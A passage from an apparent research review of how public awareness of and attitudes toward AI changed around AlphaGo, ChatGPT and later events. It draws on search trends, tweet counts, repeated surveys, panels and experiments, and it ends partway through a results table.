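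The South Korean government reacted within days. Gizmodo's *South Korea Will Try to Save Itself From the Inevitable Robot Takeover* reports that President Park Geun-hye announced plans to invest roughly $860 million in the country's AI industry by 2020. Park said Korean society was "ironically lucky" because it had learned the importance of AI from the shock before it was too late. In December 2016 the government followed with a long-term plan for an "intelligent information society".

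AlphaGo's share of this response is harder to estimate because the World Economic Forum had popularised the phrase "Fourth Industrial Revolution", meaning an expected economic transformation based on AI and related technologies, just before the match. Maeng argues that "artificial intelligence" and "Fourth Industrial Revolution" were both vague buzzwords, and that people who wanted to promote AI used that vagueness. Sung and Hwang (2017), in *A Review of Intelligent Society Studies*, likewise credit the match with bringing both terms to ordinary citizens. Park Dae-keun, an economist at Hanyang University, told the South China Morning Post that investing in AI became a popular government catchphrase after the match and that officials had paid it little attention before.

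None of these accounts is based on a survey of Koreans that used the same question before and after the match. The money, plans and headlines are on record, but the evidence for a change in public awareness is largely the judgement of academics and reporters who lived through it. Kim Yeoung-hwan, a professor of computing at KAIST, a South Korean technical university, thought the news had suddenly taught many people about AI but left a gap between the reports and the real technology. If he was right, the match raised awareness without giving people an accurate idea of what AI could do.

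Spectators as well as newspapers may have partly personified AlphaGo. *AlphaGo Case Study* (2017) compares the match to a Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a human being by its answers. In this comparison, Lee was the human witness, AlphaGo was the machine, and the watching public was the judge, whose acceptance of AlphaGo as a player mattered more than its technical performance. This interpretation is not backed by any measurement of what spectators thought, but it fits a match in which one player was a well-known man.

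### ChatGPT's search record

*How popular is ChatGPT?* (Stewart 2023), written for the research group AI Impacts twelve weeks after the launch, compares searches for ChatGPT with searches for familiar topics, because absolute numbers were not available. Over those weeks, Americans searched for ChatGPT more than for Taylor Swift or Drake. They searched for Wordle, a daily word puzzle, about three times as often as ChatGPT, even though searches for Wordle had fallen to about a third of their spring 2022 level. At its peak, then, Wordle was searched roughly nine times as often as ChatGPT was in its first three months. Wordle was also free to play on a web page, and people liked to post their results, so a product can attract enormous search interest for those reasons without any new technology.

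OpenAI became known along with its product. Before the launch, Americans usually searched for the company less than for Blockbuster Video, a rental chain that closed in 2014. Searches for OpenAI then rose about fifteenfold, to roughly the level of Samsung.

Interest in AI as a subject grew less dramatically. For most of the previous decade, people around the world had searched for AI about as often as for dinosaurs. By February 2023, AI searches had roughly tripled, reaching the level of searches for birds. Stewart measures that rise from the announcement of DALL-E 2's test version in 2022, so the figure alone doesn't show how much of it came from the image generator and how much from the chatbot.

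Searches for AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what people intend, had quadrupled in two years but were still only about as common as searches for colonising the moon. Stewart could not tell by eye whether either launch had affected them. Hardly any of the millions of people who looked up a chatbot seem to have gone on to look up alignment.

Attention to ChatGPT came in more than one wave, so it is difficult to give a single delay between its launch and its peak. On Twitter, Rauchfleisch and colleagues found a surge in the first days, a decline from mid-December until the new year, and a second rise in January. The second rise followed news of Microsoft's investment in OpenAI and of a paid version of ChatGPT, so business news revived the discussion much as it did in the newspapers.

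In early 2023, Stewart did not know whether interest in AI would grow, level off or fall back. Three years later, Google searches in the United States clearly had not shown the decline that Downs's cycle would predict. Canback (2026), in *Google Trends Analysis of AI, Sports and More in the United States*, plotted the most popular AI search terms beside sports, celebrities and other common subjects, and found that only YouTube and American football surpassed AI.

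Habit probably accounts for a good deal of this persistence. YouTube tops the list because people search for it to reach the site, and many searches for ChatGPT must have the same purpose. Canback reports using ChatGPT two to three hours a day. Someone like that may search for the name every morning without being particularly curious about AI.

### Launches that differ in fewer features

Tweet counts allow a comparison between ChatGPT and systems that shared some of its features. In *Public Perception of Generative AI on Twitter*, Miyazaki, Murayama and colleagues (2023) collected English tweets that named particular AI tools between January 2019 and 26 March 2023. They excluded retweets, accounts that behaved like bots, and tweets in which a tool's name meant something else. The table gives their totals and the daily averages from the release dates they used.

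| Tool | Kind | Release | Tweets | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | Text model, access on request | June 2020 | 237,190 | about 230 |
| DALL-E, both versions | Image generator | January 2021 | 244,373 | about 300 |
| Midjourney | Image generator | March 2022 | 350,419 | about 940 |
| Stable Diffusion | Image generator | August 2022 | 230,264 | about 1,060 |
| ChatGPT | Chatbot | November 2022 | 1,751,065 | about 15,000 |
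| Bing Chat | Chatbot | February 2023 | 12,285 | about 370 |
| GPT-4 | Text model | March 2023 | 245,174 | about 18,900 |

The averages exaggerate the differences. Tools usually attract the most talk when they are new, but the averages cover 33 months for GPT-3 and less than two weeks for GPT-4. DALL-E's average also includes fifteen quiet months before its second version appeared. Daily peaks are a fairer comparison. *Linguistic Landscape of Generative AI Perception* (Murayama, Miyazaki and colleagues, 2024) reports them for tweets in 14 languages. No earlier tool had passed about 10,000 tweets a day, but ChatGPT drew between 10,000 and 100,000.

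GPT-3, the best test of whether new ability is enough, did not draw wide public attention. Murayama and colleagues describe Twitter activity around all tools of this kind as modest throughout 2020 and 2021. ChatGPT came out two and a half years after GPT-3, used a descendant of the same technology, and drew many times more discussion. Most of the difference must therefore come from how people encountered the technology.

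The image generators gave people access to AI without a persona. Tweets increased in most languages after DALL-E 2 appeared in April 2022, and Midjourney set off a particularly strong surge in Japanese. But the attention seems to have gone mainly to these tools rather than to AI in general. In a random 10% sample of Twitter, Miyazaki and colleagues counted the users who posted with the hashtags #AI or #ArtificialIntelligence each week from May 2020. The number held steady through the releases of GPT-3, DALL-E 2, Midjourney and Stable Diffusion, then climbed rapidly from about December 2022. Google searches for AI followed the same pattern, in the United States and worldwide. ChatGPT therefore probably accounts for most of the tripling that Stewart found, though a chart scaled to the 2023 peak would make any small rise caused by the image generators hard to see.

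ChatGPT's users also advertised it by posting screenshots of their conversations. Miyazaki and colleagues recovered 93,623 prompts from these screenshots. The most common subjects included rap lyrics, translation, role-playing games, poems and recipes, but no subject accounted for even 1% of the prompts. Because ChatGPT would attempt almost anything, people with very different tastes had a reason to try it and something to show their friends. An image generator could not offer as much variety. This generality is an ability, but most people discovered it only because they could use the system.

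The 2023 rows don't fit well with the simple explanation that a human-like manner draws attention. Bing Chat was a chatbot from a much larger company than OpenAI, but it drew about 370 tweets a day. The search terms are surely part of the reason, since they would have missed tweets that called it "Bing" or "the new Bing". GPT-4 was a stronger model with no new persona, and it drew more tweets a day in its first two weeks than ChatGPT averaged. GPT-3 had also been a strong new model, but GPT-4 reached a public that already knew ChatGPT and could try GPT-4 in its paid version. A display of ability may attract attention only if people have already used something similar.

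#### Voice assistants

Siri and Amazon's voice assistant, Alexa, would be the natural test of whether products with a human-like manner but modest abilities draw public attention to AI. Nobody appears to have published data on searches for AI before and after either launch. The closest record for Siri is the count of American newspaper coverage of AI, which was the same in 2011 as in 2010, but this measures editors' interest rather than the public's.

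South Korea is a better test because its telephone companies launched voice assistants within a year of the AlphaGo match. For *Multi-Category Sentiment Analysis for Social Opinion Related to Artificial Intelligence on Social Media* (2018), Sang Won Lee, Chang Wook Choi and colleagues counted how many articles containing the Korean term for artificial intelligence appeared each day in 2016 and 2017 on Naver, the country's main web portal. They treated days with unusually many articles as events and analysed eleven events that had clear keywords and reader comments.

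The match produced the longest burst of Korean news about AI, from 9 to 17 March 2016, and its announcement in January also produced one. Three launches of voice assistants did too: SK Telecom's NUGU in August 2016, KT's Giga Genie in January 2017 and Samsung's Bixby in March 2017. None of these three bursts lasted more than three days. Personified products could therefore draw news coverage to AI, though for less time than the match did. Press releases may have inflated the article counts for the launches.

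The researchers also ran 171,454 reader comments through a program that labels each one with an emotion. Happiness was the most common emotion in ten of the eleven events, but the program was right only about 74% of the time on test data and tended to label satire as happiness. Both happiness and anger were higher during the match than at the announcement, but many commenters were cheering for Lee Sedol, so that happiness was hardly enthusiasm for AI.

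The two speakers are easier to compare because they were the same kind of product. NUGU was the country's first, and comments about it were mostly curious and hopeful. When Giga Genie followed less than five months later, more readers complained about its faults or made fun of it, and a higher share of comments expressed disgust. Novelty seems to explain much of the favorable response to NUGU, and a human-like voice did not preserve that novelty for Giga Genie.

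#### ChatGPT where it was hard to use

In China, Weibo users posted far more about ChatGPT than about Baidu's chatbot, Ernie Bot, even though ChatGPT was harder to access because users had to get round restrictions. Tian, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Last Week with ChatGPT*, collected 145,219 Weibo posts about ChatGPT from its first five months and 25,462 about Ernie Bot over 14 months. ChatGPT therefore had about 16 times as many posts a month.

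ChatGPT and Ernie Bot are both chatbots, so a conversational manner can't explain the difference in attention, and Ernie Bot drew less even though it was easier to access. ChatGPT came first and was already famous abroad, and Chinese users could watch videos of what it did. For many of them it must have been more like AlphaGo, a foreign system that they saw perform but could not easily try. The comparison is uneven, since one count covers a launch period and the other includes many later months, when any product would have lost its novelty. Even so, it suggests that once a system is news worldwide, it can attract attention from people who can't try it themselves.

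#### Recent cases without a usable series

Some of the most interesting recent events have no comparable measurements. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek attracted worldwide attention with a capable, freely available chatbot. Because human-like chatbots were no longer new, measuring the public response would help separate the effect of news about ability and national rivalry from the appeal of a human-like product. So far, the measurements cover only articles, in which DeepSeek appeared about half as often as ChatGPT over the year.

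Two developments of 2026 would be even better tests, because the public could not readily use or judge them. Anthropic restricted its model Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations, and AI systems proved mathematical theorems that had defeated specialists for decades. If demonstrations alone draw public attention, both should have raised searches for AI, but no published data series isolates the effect of either one. Cawley reported that American searches for "AI" were falling in October 2026, soon after several of the proofs came out. The change of name was under way at the same time, so the fall doesn't show whether the proofs affected public attention.

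### Who joined the discussion, and whether anyone changed their mind

Rauchfleisch and colleagues analysed 3.8 million tweets about ChatGPT, posted by 1.6 million users in 117 countries between 30 November 2022 and 1 February 2023. They attributed most of the growth in criticism to a composition effect. A language model classified each tweet as positive, neutral or negative towards ChatGPT, and agreed with human readers 87% of the time. Over the whole period, 51% of tweets were neutral and 31% were positive, so negative tweets were a minority.

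A small invented example shows how a composition effect can change the average.

| | Users | Favourable | Neutral | Critical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First week, early users | 10 | 6 | 3 | 1 |
| Fifth week, the same early users | 10 | 6 | 3 | 1 |
| Fifth week, newcomers | 20 | 4 | 6 | 10 |
| Fifth week, everyone | 30 | 10 | 9 | 11 |

The favourable share falls from 60% to 33%, and the critical share rises from 10% to 37%. All ten early users kept their original opinions, but a journalist comparing the two weeks might write that people had turned against ChatGPT.

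The real data show a similar pattern, with occupation helping to predict when people joined and what they said. Rauchfleisch and colleagues inferred jobs from users' profiles and matched them with official ratings of the skills those jobs require. Users were about 10% more likely to join at any given moment for each extra point of programming skill, and about 3% less likely for each extra point of writing skill. Mathematical skill was associated with more positive tweets, while each extra point of writing skill lowered the odds of a positive tweet by about 10%. Statisticians, security analysts and programmers joined early, and writers and editors joined later. These tendencies are modest, but they can shift an average across more than a million people.

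Users in Japan, Saudi Arabia and Sweden were among the quickest to join, and those in Pakistan, Brazil and Malaysia were among the slowest. People in countries that score high on individualism tended to join early and to be more critical, although early users were generally cheerful and late ones sceptical.

The evidence supports the first half of the composition story, that users who joined the discussion later were less positive on average, better than it supports the second. The analysis compared users by the date of their first tweet and their average stance, so it can't show whether early users became less positive over time. The topic of the day may also have affected how positive new users were. On 10 December, a user's tweet about making a children's book with ChatGPT and other AI tools angered writers, editors and art directors. People who first spoke up that day were reacting to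 a particular grievance, and some might have been more positive if they had joined the discussion over something else, such as a funny poem.

Miyazaki and colleagues dealt with part of this problem, on a smaller scale, by following the same people over time. They examined tweets with AI hashtags from 3,000 users in 30 occupations for 60 days before and after each person first mentioned one of the new tools. More of them posted about AI afterwards, though the number fell slightly over the following weeks. The overall sentiment of their posts did not change. Illustrators were among the few exceptions and became more positive at first, although they were the group most hostile to the image generators. The finding covers only people who used AI hashtags, but it is consistent with the idea that a new tool can make people talk about AI more without changing their opinion of it.

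Journalists' posts are a partial exception. *Journalists, Emotions, and the Introduction of Generative AI Chatbots* (2024) finds that their tweets became more positive in tone after ChatGPT's launch. To check whether journalists were echoing the public mood, the researchers adjusted for daily searches for "chatgpt", and the difference remained. This check is weak, though, because almost nobody searched for that word before the launch and because search counts measure interest rather than mood.

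Tian and colleagues found that most Weibo posts about ChatGPT in education were neutral, and that the rest were more often negative than positive. They also found that attitudes improved after GPT-4 came out in March 2023, and read this as a response to a better product. The improvement could equally be another composition effect, since they compared all the posts from one period with all the posts from the next without checking whether the same people had written them.

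Some of the rise in posts about AI came from cryptocurrency promoters, who had begun adding #AI to their posts to reach a larger audience. When Miyazaki and colleagues examined which words became typical of AI tweets after ChatGPT's release, the top five outside the names of AI tools included "memecoins" and "binance", the name of a cryptocurrency exchange. The promoters' posts also account for most of a brief improvement in the overall sentiment of AI tweets in early 2023, while sentiment on the other topics showed no abrupt change.

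## Repeated surveys of awareness and attitudes

Pollsters can reach people who don't search for AI or post about it, and they can track awareness and opinions of AI by repeating the same questions. But most pollsters asked about AI once a year or less, so they were rarely collecting answers when an important event happened.

### How many people have heard a lot about AI

The Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, has asked US adults five times how much they have heard or read about AI. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) gives the results.

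| Dates of the survey | A lot | A little | Nothing at all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12–18 December 2022 | 26% | 59% | 15% |
| 31 July–6 August 2023 | 33% | 56% | 10% |
| 12–18 August 2024 | 40% | 53% | 6% |
| 9–15 June 2025 | 47% | 48% | 5% |
| 17–23 February 2026 (new wording) | 48% | 48% | 3% |

The first survey began twelve days after OpenAI released ChatGPT, so the series has no baseline from before the launch. The table would look the same whether awareness had jumped from 15% to 26% in those twelve days or had not changed at all.

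The last row also needs care because Pew dropped the question's introduction in 2026. Until 2025, the introduction explained that AI learns tasks humans typically do, such as recognising speech or pictures. It may have reminded people of products they had heard about, or it may have made AI sound more technical than they had imagined. To measure its effect, Pew would have had to give each version to a random half of the same sample. The rise from 47% to 48% is therefore poor evidence that awareness has stopped rising. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives better evidence because it used the same wording in both of its surveys. It reports that 78% of American adults had heard at least a moderate amount about AI in February and March 2026, and 76% had in June and July, a difference within the margin of error.

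From 2022 to 2025, the share of people who told Pew they had heard "a lot" about AI rose by seven points between each survey and the next. This steady climb is some evidence against the idea that ChatGPT's launch was decisive, since a single event that told the whole country about AI should produce one jump followed by a flat line. The evidence is limited, however, because people probably answer "a lot" only after hearing about a subject many times. If that takes 60 stories, people who come across ten, four and two stories a month after the launch would reach that point after 6, 15 and 30 months. A single event that permanently raised coverage could therefore produce a climb lasting years. A series of smaller events could do the same, and surveys taken eight to twelve months apart cannot distinguish between the two explanations. The climb does show that the launch period alone was not enough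 to produce the full rise, since the share who had heard a lot nearly doubled after December 2022.

The evenness of the steps is probably partly luck. Pew also asked about ChatGPT by name, and the share who had heard nothing about it rose from 27% in July 2023 to 34% in early 2024, then fell to 20% a year later. Millions of Americans are unlikely to have forgotten ChatGPT by early 2024, so some of the rise must come from differences between the samples or questionnaires. The awareness series could contain the same kind of error.

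In August 2024, nearly two years after ChatGPT's launch, 94% of adults had heard at least a little about AI, but only 72% had heard of chatbots "like ChatGPT, Gemini or Copilot". At least 22% must therefore have heard of AI from something other than chatbots. Awareness of chatbots has since moved closer to awareness of AI in general. The share who had heard a lot about chatbots rose from 28% in August 2024 to 44% in February 2026, only four points below the equivalent share for AI.

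### What people think of first

In February 2026, Pew Research Center also asked people to name, in their own words, the first type of AI that came to mind. *What do Americans think AI is?* (2026) reports that 29% named chatbots, in general or by brand. Robots and science fiction came second with 8%, followed by images and videos with 7%, and generative AI and language models with 6%.

Further down the list, only 2% named virtual assistants, although 35% of adults in the same survey owned a smart speaker such as an Amazon Echo. People can evidently own a talking device with a name for years without it becoming their main idea of AI. Chatbots are less human-like in one respect, since most people type to them, yet far more people thought of them first. What chatbots can do and how much people have heard about them probably matter more here than a voice.

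No category on Pew's list covers chess, Go or any other game, though a few such answers could be among the 16% that Pew classed as "other". The question is an imperfect test of whether people remember AlphaGo, because asking about types of AI invites people to name products, and someone who remembers the match well might still answer "chatbots". Pew had never asked the question before, so nobody knows how Americans would have answered in 2016 or 2021.

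Answers to another Pew question suggest that the meaning of "AI" may have shifted. The share of adults who said they interacted with AI at least several times a day fell from 28% in December 2022 to 22% in February 2024, although use of ChatGPT was growing. It then rose to 36% in February 2026. One possible reason for the dip is that people in 2022 were counting spam filters and film recommendations, whereas by 2024 they were thinking of chatbots, which most of them did not use. If so, ChatGPT changed what people took "AI" to mean in surveys, which complicates every comparison of opinions from before and after its launch.

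### Attitudes before and after ChatGPT

Some researchers had asked about AI before the launch and repeated their questions afterwards. Baumann, Urman and colleagues (2025), in *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom*, surveyed 1,514 adults in Switzerland in January and February 2022 and a separate sample of 1,488 in July and August 2023. Both samples had quotas for age, gender and language region. Respondents read a short definition of AI and then judged whether its use was acceptable in seven kinds of decision.

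The share who found AI "not acceptable at all" rose from 23% to 30%, and the share who wanted humans to decide without any help from AI rose from 18% to 26%. Acceptance fell by a statistically significant amount in four of the seven kinds of decision. Chance is unlikely to explain these changes, because two random samples of this size would usually differ by less than about three points if opinion had not changed.

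The cause is much less certain. The 17 months between the surveys also included the rival chatbots and expert warnings that followed ChatGPT, and AI's share of Swiss news grew steeply. Everyone in Switzerland lived through all of this, so there is no comparison group. Baumann and colleagues therefore write that the boom "is associated with" lower acceptance. People may also have understood "AI" differently in the second survey. The definition's examples included Alexa, Siri and self-driving cars, but a respondent in 2023 may have pictured a chatbot that invents facts, and reasonably not wanted it to make important decisions.

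A US poll found a similar fall in favourable views. Morning Consult's *TechPulse 2023* (2023) compares a survey from 2021 with one of about 2,200 adults in late April 2023. The share who thought the positives of more AI in everyday life outweighed the negatives fell from 48% to 38%. People's ratings of their own knowledge hardly changed. In both years 47% said they knew a little about AI, and the share who had never heard of it was 11% in 2021 and 12% in 2023. Stevens Institute of Technology, which commissioned the poll, also highlighted unchanged knowledge and greater wariness in the headline of its *TechPulse Report* (2023).

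This can be consistent with Pew's finding that more people had heard a lot about AI in August 2023 than in December 2022, because people can hear more about a subject without feeling that they know more about it. Trying a chatbot might even have led some people to rate their own knowledge lower. If both polls are right, people heard more about AI in ChatGPT's first months and viewed it less favourably, but did not feel better informed.

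*Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (2024) provides the closest survey evidence on whether the human-like manner of chatbots contributed to the unease. It covers nationally representative surveys of American adults in 2021 and 2023. Between the two years, people became more inclined to see AI as having a mind and felt more threatened by it. Moral concern for AI systems also rose, as did support for banning technologies related to AI sentience (the capacity to have feelings). These changes could have occurred because talking to a machine, or reading about people who do, makes it seem more like a person, or because people were impressed by how well the machine wrote. Two surveys, one before ChatGPT's launch and one after, cannot separate these explanations.

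Results can also change because the researchers changed their method. In March 2021 and April 2023, Jason Jones and Steven Skiena asked two samples of nearly 500 American adults each about artificial general intelligence. According to Stony Brook University's *What Does the American Public Really Think of AI?* (2024), people in the second sample believed more strongly that someone could build such a system and were more firmly against giving it the same rights as a human. Both samples weakly favoured building one, with no statistically significant change. But Google closed the survey service that supplied the first sample, so Jones and Skiena recruited the second through Prolific, a website where people sign up for paid studies. Its participants may well be more familiar with new technology than the average adult. The stronger belief in 2023 could therefore be partly a composition effect,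 like the one that made the Twitter discussion more critical.

The answers about rights are consistent with the rise in moral concern, because a person can think it wrong to be cruel to a machine that might have feelings and still find it absurd to let it vote.

Britain's Public Attitudes to Data and AI Tracker Survey is one of the longer-running series outside the United States and, unlike Pew's awareness series, began before ChatGPT. It found that the public grew more pessimistic about AI's effect on society between 2021 and 2023, partly because of worries about data and privacy. Those worries predate chatbots, which suggests that some of the change had little to do with either a new ability or a human-like manner.

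Most of these before-and-after comparisons also have only one survey on each side of ChatGPT's launch, so they can't show when in the interval opinion changed. If Swiss or American views of AI were already getting worse in the summer of 2022, the two surveys would show the same fall, and ChatGPT would be blamed for a decline that began before its launch.

### What a panel can show

A panel survey questions the same people more than once, so it can show individual changes that separate samples cannot. Suppose 40 people in a sample of 100 favour AI before some event, and 40 in another sample of 100 favour it afterwards. Individual opinions may still have changed. A panel might show that 15 people stopped favouring AI and 15 others started, so that 30 in 100 changed their minds. Comparing only people who answered both times also rules out a composition effect, in which the result changes because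 the sample contains different people.

Panels are more precise as well. People differ a great deal in how they feel about AI, and with two separate samples some of the apparent change comes from who happened to be in each. In a panel those lasting differences between people cancel out. With *n* people in each survey, the typical error in the measured change is:

error = s × √(2 × (1 − r) ÷ n)

Here *s* is the standard deviation, which measures how widely answers spread around the average, and *r* is the correlation between a person's first and second answers. For separate samples *r* is zero, but if *r* is 0.5, the error shrinks by about 30%.

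The Annenberg survey illustrates the gain, because 1,241 of its respondents took part both times. Opposition to new data centres in people's own area rose from 49% to 61% in about four months. If the two rounds are treated as separate samples, the estimated increase is between 6.9 and 16.6 points. Using the answers of the people who took part twice narrows that range by about a quarter, to between 9.0 and 16.1 points. Over the same months, the share who expected AI to have a negative effect on the country went from 42% to 39%, which is no clear change. Attitudes to data centres can evidently change substantially without a clear change in attitudes to AI itself.

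The panel also shows that the awareness answers are imprecise. The total hardly changed between the two surveys, but the correlation between people's first and second answers about how much they had heard was only 0.56, so many people must have changed their answers. Since the amount a person has heard can't fall, someone who goes from "a lot" to "a moderate amount" most likely answered carelessly or changed their idea of what counts as a lot.

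#### The same Danes in 2022 and 2024

Only one panel in this section began before ChatGPT. In the spring of 2022, researchers in central Denmark asked adults whether the benefits of AI in healthcare outweighed the risks, and in 2024 they put the same question to 5,899 of them again. Some of them had changed their minds. The share who expected mainly benefits fell from 40% to 35%, and the share who expected mainly risks doubled from 3.3% to 6.7%.

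By 2024, one in five respondents had tried ChatGPT. Those who had were much more favourable to AI in healthcare, but most of this gap existed before ChatGPT did. When the same people were surveyed in 2022, 62% of its future users already expected mainly benefits, against 35% of the others. Readers of a survey taken only in 2024 might have concluded that using ChatGPT made people more favourable.

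Some of the difference between ChatGPT users and non-users did emerge later, among people who had been unsure in 2022. Of those who later tried ChatGPT, 29% came to expect mainly benefits, compared with 14% of those who didn't. After adjusting for age, sex, education and diabetes, the researchers estimated that using ChatGPT roughly tripled the odds of moving to that view rather than staying unsure. There was no clear sign that ChatGPT led people who already had an opinion to switch to a different one, though users were less likely to become unsure.

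The estimate could still mislead because nobody assigned these people to use ChatGPT. Growing curiosity about technology might have led an unsure person both to try the chatbot and to warm to medical AI, and only an experiment can rule this out. The participants were also unusual. Their average age was about 65, roughly half had diabetes, and they were a small group of volunteers from the more than 90,000 people first invited.

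The least expected result was that attitudes toward AI in healthcare worsened even more among people who had not used ChatGPT than among those who had. About a quarter of the non-users had never heard of ChatGPT. A chatbot's manner can hardly have directly affected people who never talked to one, so the news, other people's stories or a more general change of mood must account for much of the decline.

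### A survey taken every day

Jones (2025), in *Americans' Support for AI Development Measured Daily with Open Data*, tried to fix the problem of timing. Since 18 April 2024, software has recruited about 11 new American adults a day through Prolific and asked how far they agree with the statement "I support further development of artificial intelligence". Answers range from −3 (strongly disagree) to +3 (strongly agree). Jones personally pays a few dollars a day for the survey, which had 8,551 respondents by the end of May 2026.

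Average support rose for a year, from about +1.0 to about +1.5, and then fell to about +0.5. Jones dates the turn to 18 April 2025, with a standard error of 19 days, so it probably came between mid-March and late May. The method fits one straight line before the turn and another after it, so it would produce a date even if the change had been gradual. Looking for an event on 18 April to explain the turn is therefore unwise.

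Two sets of figures in the work need correcting. Jones gives the average for the first 30 days as 0.99, with a 95% interval from 0.94 to 1.03. But those 30 days include only about 330 respondents, and the interval Jones gives for the difference between men and women implies that individual answers have a standard deviation of about 1.6. The interval for the average should therefore run from about 0.82 to 1.16, nearly four times as wide. The rise in the first year is still too large to be chance. A summary also describes support as falling from +1.5 to +0.5 "over 25 months", but that is the length of the whole survey, which started near +1.0. Support stood near +1.5 only in the spring of 2025, so the fall took about 13 months, roughly half as long as stated.

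The peak may also have been a little lower than +1.5. Men averaged 1.34 over the whole period and women 0.67, which puts the overall average near 1.0. A straight climb from 1.0 to 1.5 followed by a straight fall to 0.5 would average about 1.1.

#### How large an event would have to be

A daily survey sounds ideal for measuring the effect of a product launch or a scandal, but 11 people a day are very few. Suppose one compares the average for a period before an event with the average for an equally long period after it. The smallest difference that clearly exceeds chance is:

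difference = 1.96 × s × √(2 ÷ n)

Again, *s* is the standard deviation, here 1.6, and *n* is the number of people in each period. A true effect of exactly that size would still go undetected half the time. An effect must be larger to have a four-in-five chance of being detected, so 2.8 replaces 1.96 in the formula.

| Period on each side of the event | People in each period | Smallest difference beyond chance | Effect with a four-in-five chance of detection |
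|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 11 | 1.3 | 1.9 |
| 1 week | 77 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| 30 days | 330 | 0.24 | 0.35 |
| 90 days | 990 | 0.14 | 0.20 |

The entire rise in the survey's first year was about 0.5. An event would have to move opinion by more than that within days to show up reliably in a comparison of two weeks. With 30 days on each side, the effect would have to be about 0.35, equivalent to roughly one adult in six moving two steps down the scale and staying there, and few events can have done that. Longer periods include more people, but the trend can then be mistaken for the effect of an event. While support was falling, the trend alone would have lowered the average by about 0.2 from one 90-day period to the next.

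The survey can date a lasting change to within a few weeks, but it would miss most short-lived reactions. Its lack of visible jumps is therefore not evidence that launches and demonstrations had no effect on opinion.

#### Why support fell

Respondents could explain their answers in a few sentences, and 5,965 did. Jones suspected that they were increasingly mentioning water and electricity, which data centres use in large amounts, and searched the explanations for those words. The odds of a mention rose about 6.5-fold each year, so if 1% of explanations had mentioned them at the start of a year, about 6% would have done so at the end. Jones doesn't show that this concern caused the fall in support. People who had turned against AI for some other reason may have picked up a familiar argument. Still, together with the Annenberg figures on data centres, the trend suggests that building them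 near people's homes draws attention to AI, separately from demonstrations of ability and human-like products.

Support fell faster among younger people, who are also the heaviest users. Gottfried and colleagues likewise found that adults under 30 used AI more than older adults and were more likely to expect harm from it. Yet in the Annenberg survey of summer 2026, only 29% of frequent users expected AI to be bad for the country, compared with 54% of people who had not used it in the past month. Across the whole population, people who use AI more tend to approve of it more, as they did in Denmark, but the generation that uses it most is not the most favourable.

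Other polls support the general direction, which matters because people on Prolific don't perfectly represent the country. Quinnipiac University's March 2026 poll, *The Age of Artificial Intelligence*, found that Americans were using AI more, while a growing number saw it doing more harm than good in their daily lives and in education.

The fall looks less dramatic beside an older series. From 2020 to 2022, Jones and Skiena ran a weekly survey on whether Americans opposed or supported the development of AI. In April 2022, seven months before ChatGPT was released, the average was 4.48 on a scale from 1 to 7, which corresponds to +0.48 on the newer scale. Support in May 2026 was about the same. The comparison is only approximate because the older question offered opposition and support as equal choices, while respondents to the newer one say whether they agree with a favourable statement, which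 tends to produce more favourable answers.

In 2025, Jones extended the upward trend and predicted that support would be +2.0 in April 2026, but the survey found +0.5 about a month after that date. The revised prediction extends the downward trend, with support falling to +0.01 in December 2026 and below zero in 2027.

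## Experiments on trying a chatbot, human-like presentation and reading warnings

The Danish panel could not fully separate the effect of using ChatGPT from differences between people who choose to use it and people who don't. An experiment solves that problem by assigning the chatbot at random. If a computer randomly splits 1,000 volunteers into two groups, enthusiasts and sceptics will each be divided roughly evenly between them, as will people who happened to read an alarming story about AI that morning. If the groups' later answers differ by more than chance would produce, the cause must be the difference in how the researchers treated them.

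Random assignment can also separate the effects of features that arrive together in a real launch. In the invented example below, researchers randomly assign 400 people to four equal groups and count how many in each group look up AI during the following week.

| | Plain system | Human-like system |
|---|---|---|
| People only watch it | 5 in 100 | 6 in 100 |
| People use it themselves | 10 in 100 | 20 in 100 |

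AlphaGo's match resembles the top left cell (5), and ChatGPT's launch resembles the bottom right (20). We can't tell from those two numbers alone whether access or manner made the difference. With all four, we can see that the human-like manner matters mainly when people also have access in this example, since it adds one person among those who watch and ten among those who use the system.

Participants in a short online experiment usually try the system once, alone, for a few minutes, without the news stories and conversations that come with a real launch. Researchers often ask their questions within the same half hour, so they cannot tell how quickly an effect fades.

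A bigger problem for studying attention is that researchers pay participants to look, whereas in ordinary life people choose whether to look at a story about AI. These experiments are therefore much better at showing what people think once they have noticed AI than at showing what makes them notice it.

Assigning people to use a chatbot also removes the choice that real users make. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) compares conversations with AI and human partners, which averaged about a dozen exchanges. The benefit of AI support depended on people having chosen it, but their preferences shifted even when they had not. A chatbot may therefore affect people assigned to use it differently from the millions who tried ChatGPT out of curiosity.

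### Trying a chatbot

In April 2023 many people had never used a chatbot, so researchers could still study how people reacted to their first conversation with one. *First interactions with generative chatbots shape local but not global sentiments* (Schmidt, Bersch and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment with 220 people. Some had a short conversation with a chatbot based on GPT-3.5, the family of models behind the original ChatGPT, and the others had none. The researchers then measured fear of the chatbot, enjoyment of it and how human it seemed, along with feelings about AI in medicine, recruitment and government.

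People who had talked to the chatbot feared it less and enjoyed it more, but they also became more critical and realistic about its abilities. Their fear of AI in medicine fell too, but not their fear of more abstract or speculative uses. Their hope about what AI could do for society did not change.

The experiment detected no effects on wider attitudes, but this is weaker evidence than the effects it detected on feelings about the chatbot. An experiment with 110 people in each group has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.38 standard deviations, and it will often miss smaller ones. A ten-minute chat could plausibly shift someone's view of AI in general by less than that. Schmidt and colleagues fairly call the 220-person experiment a proof of concept.

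A larger experiment, *Rage Against the Machine?* (Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia, 2024), did find an effect on general attitudes. The researchers recruited 1,041 working-age adults in the United Kingdom through the polling company YouGov in July 2023. Everyone did three written tasks: improving a rude and badly spelled email about a workplace dispute, judging two opposing texts on universal basic income, and answering questions about a difficult passage. The researchers encouraged a random 504 participants to use ChatGPT and told the other 537 not to. The best tenth of each group earned a bonus, so the ChatGPT group had no advantage in winning it.

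The table shows the share of the control group who agreed with each statement, or thought the event likely within five years, and how much that share differed in the ChatGPT group.

| Statement | Without ChatGPT | Difference with ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| People like me are likely to benefit from AI | 62% | +8.8 points |
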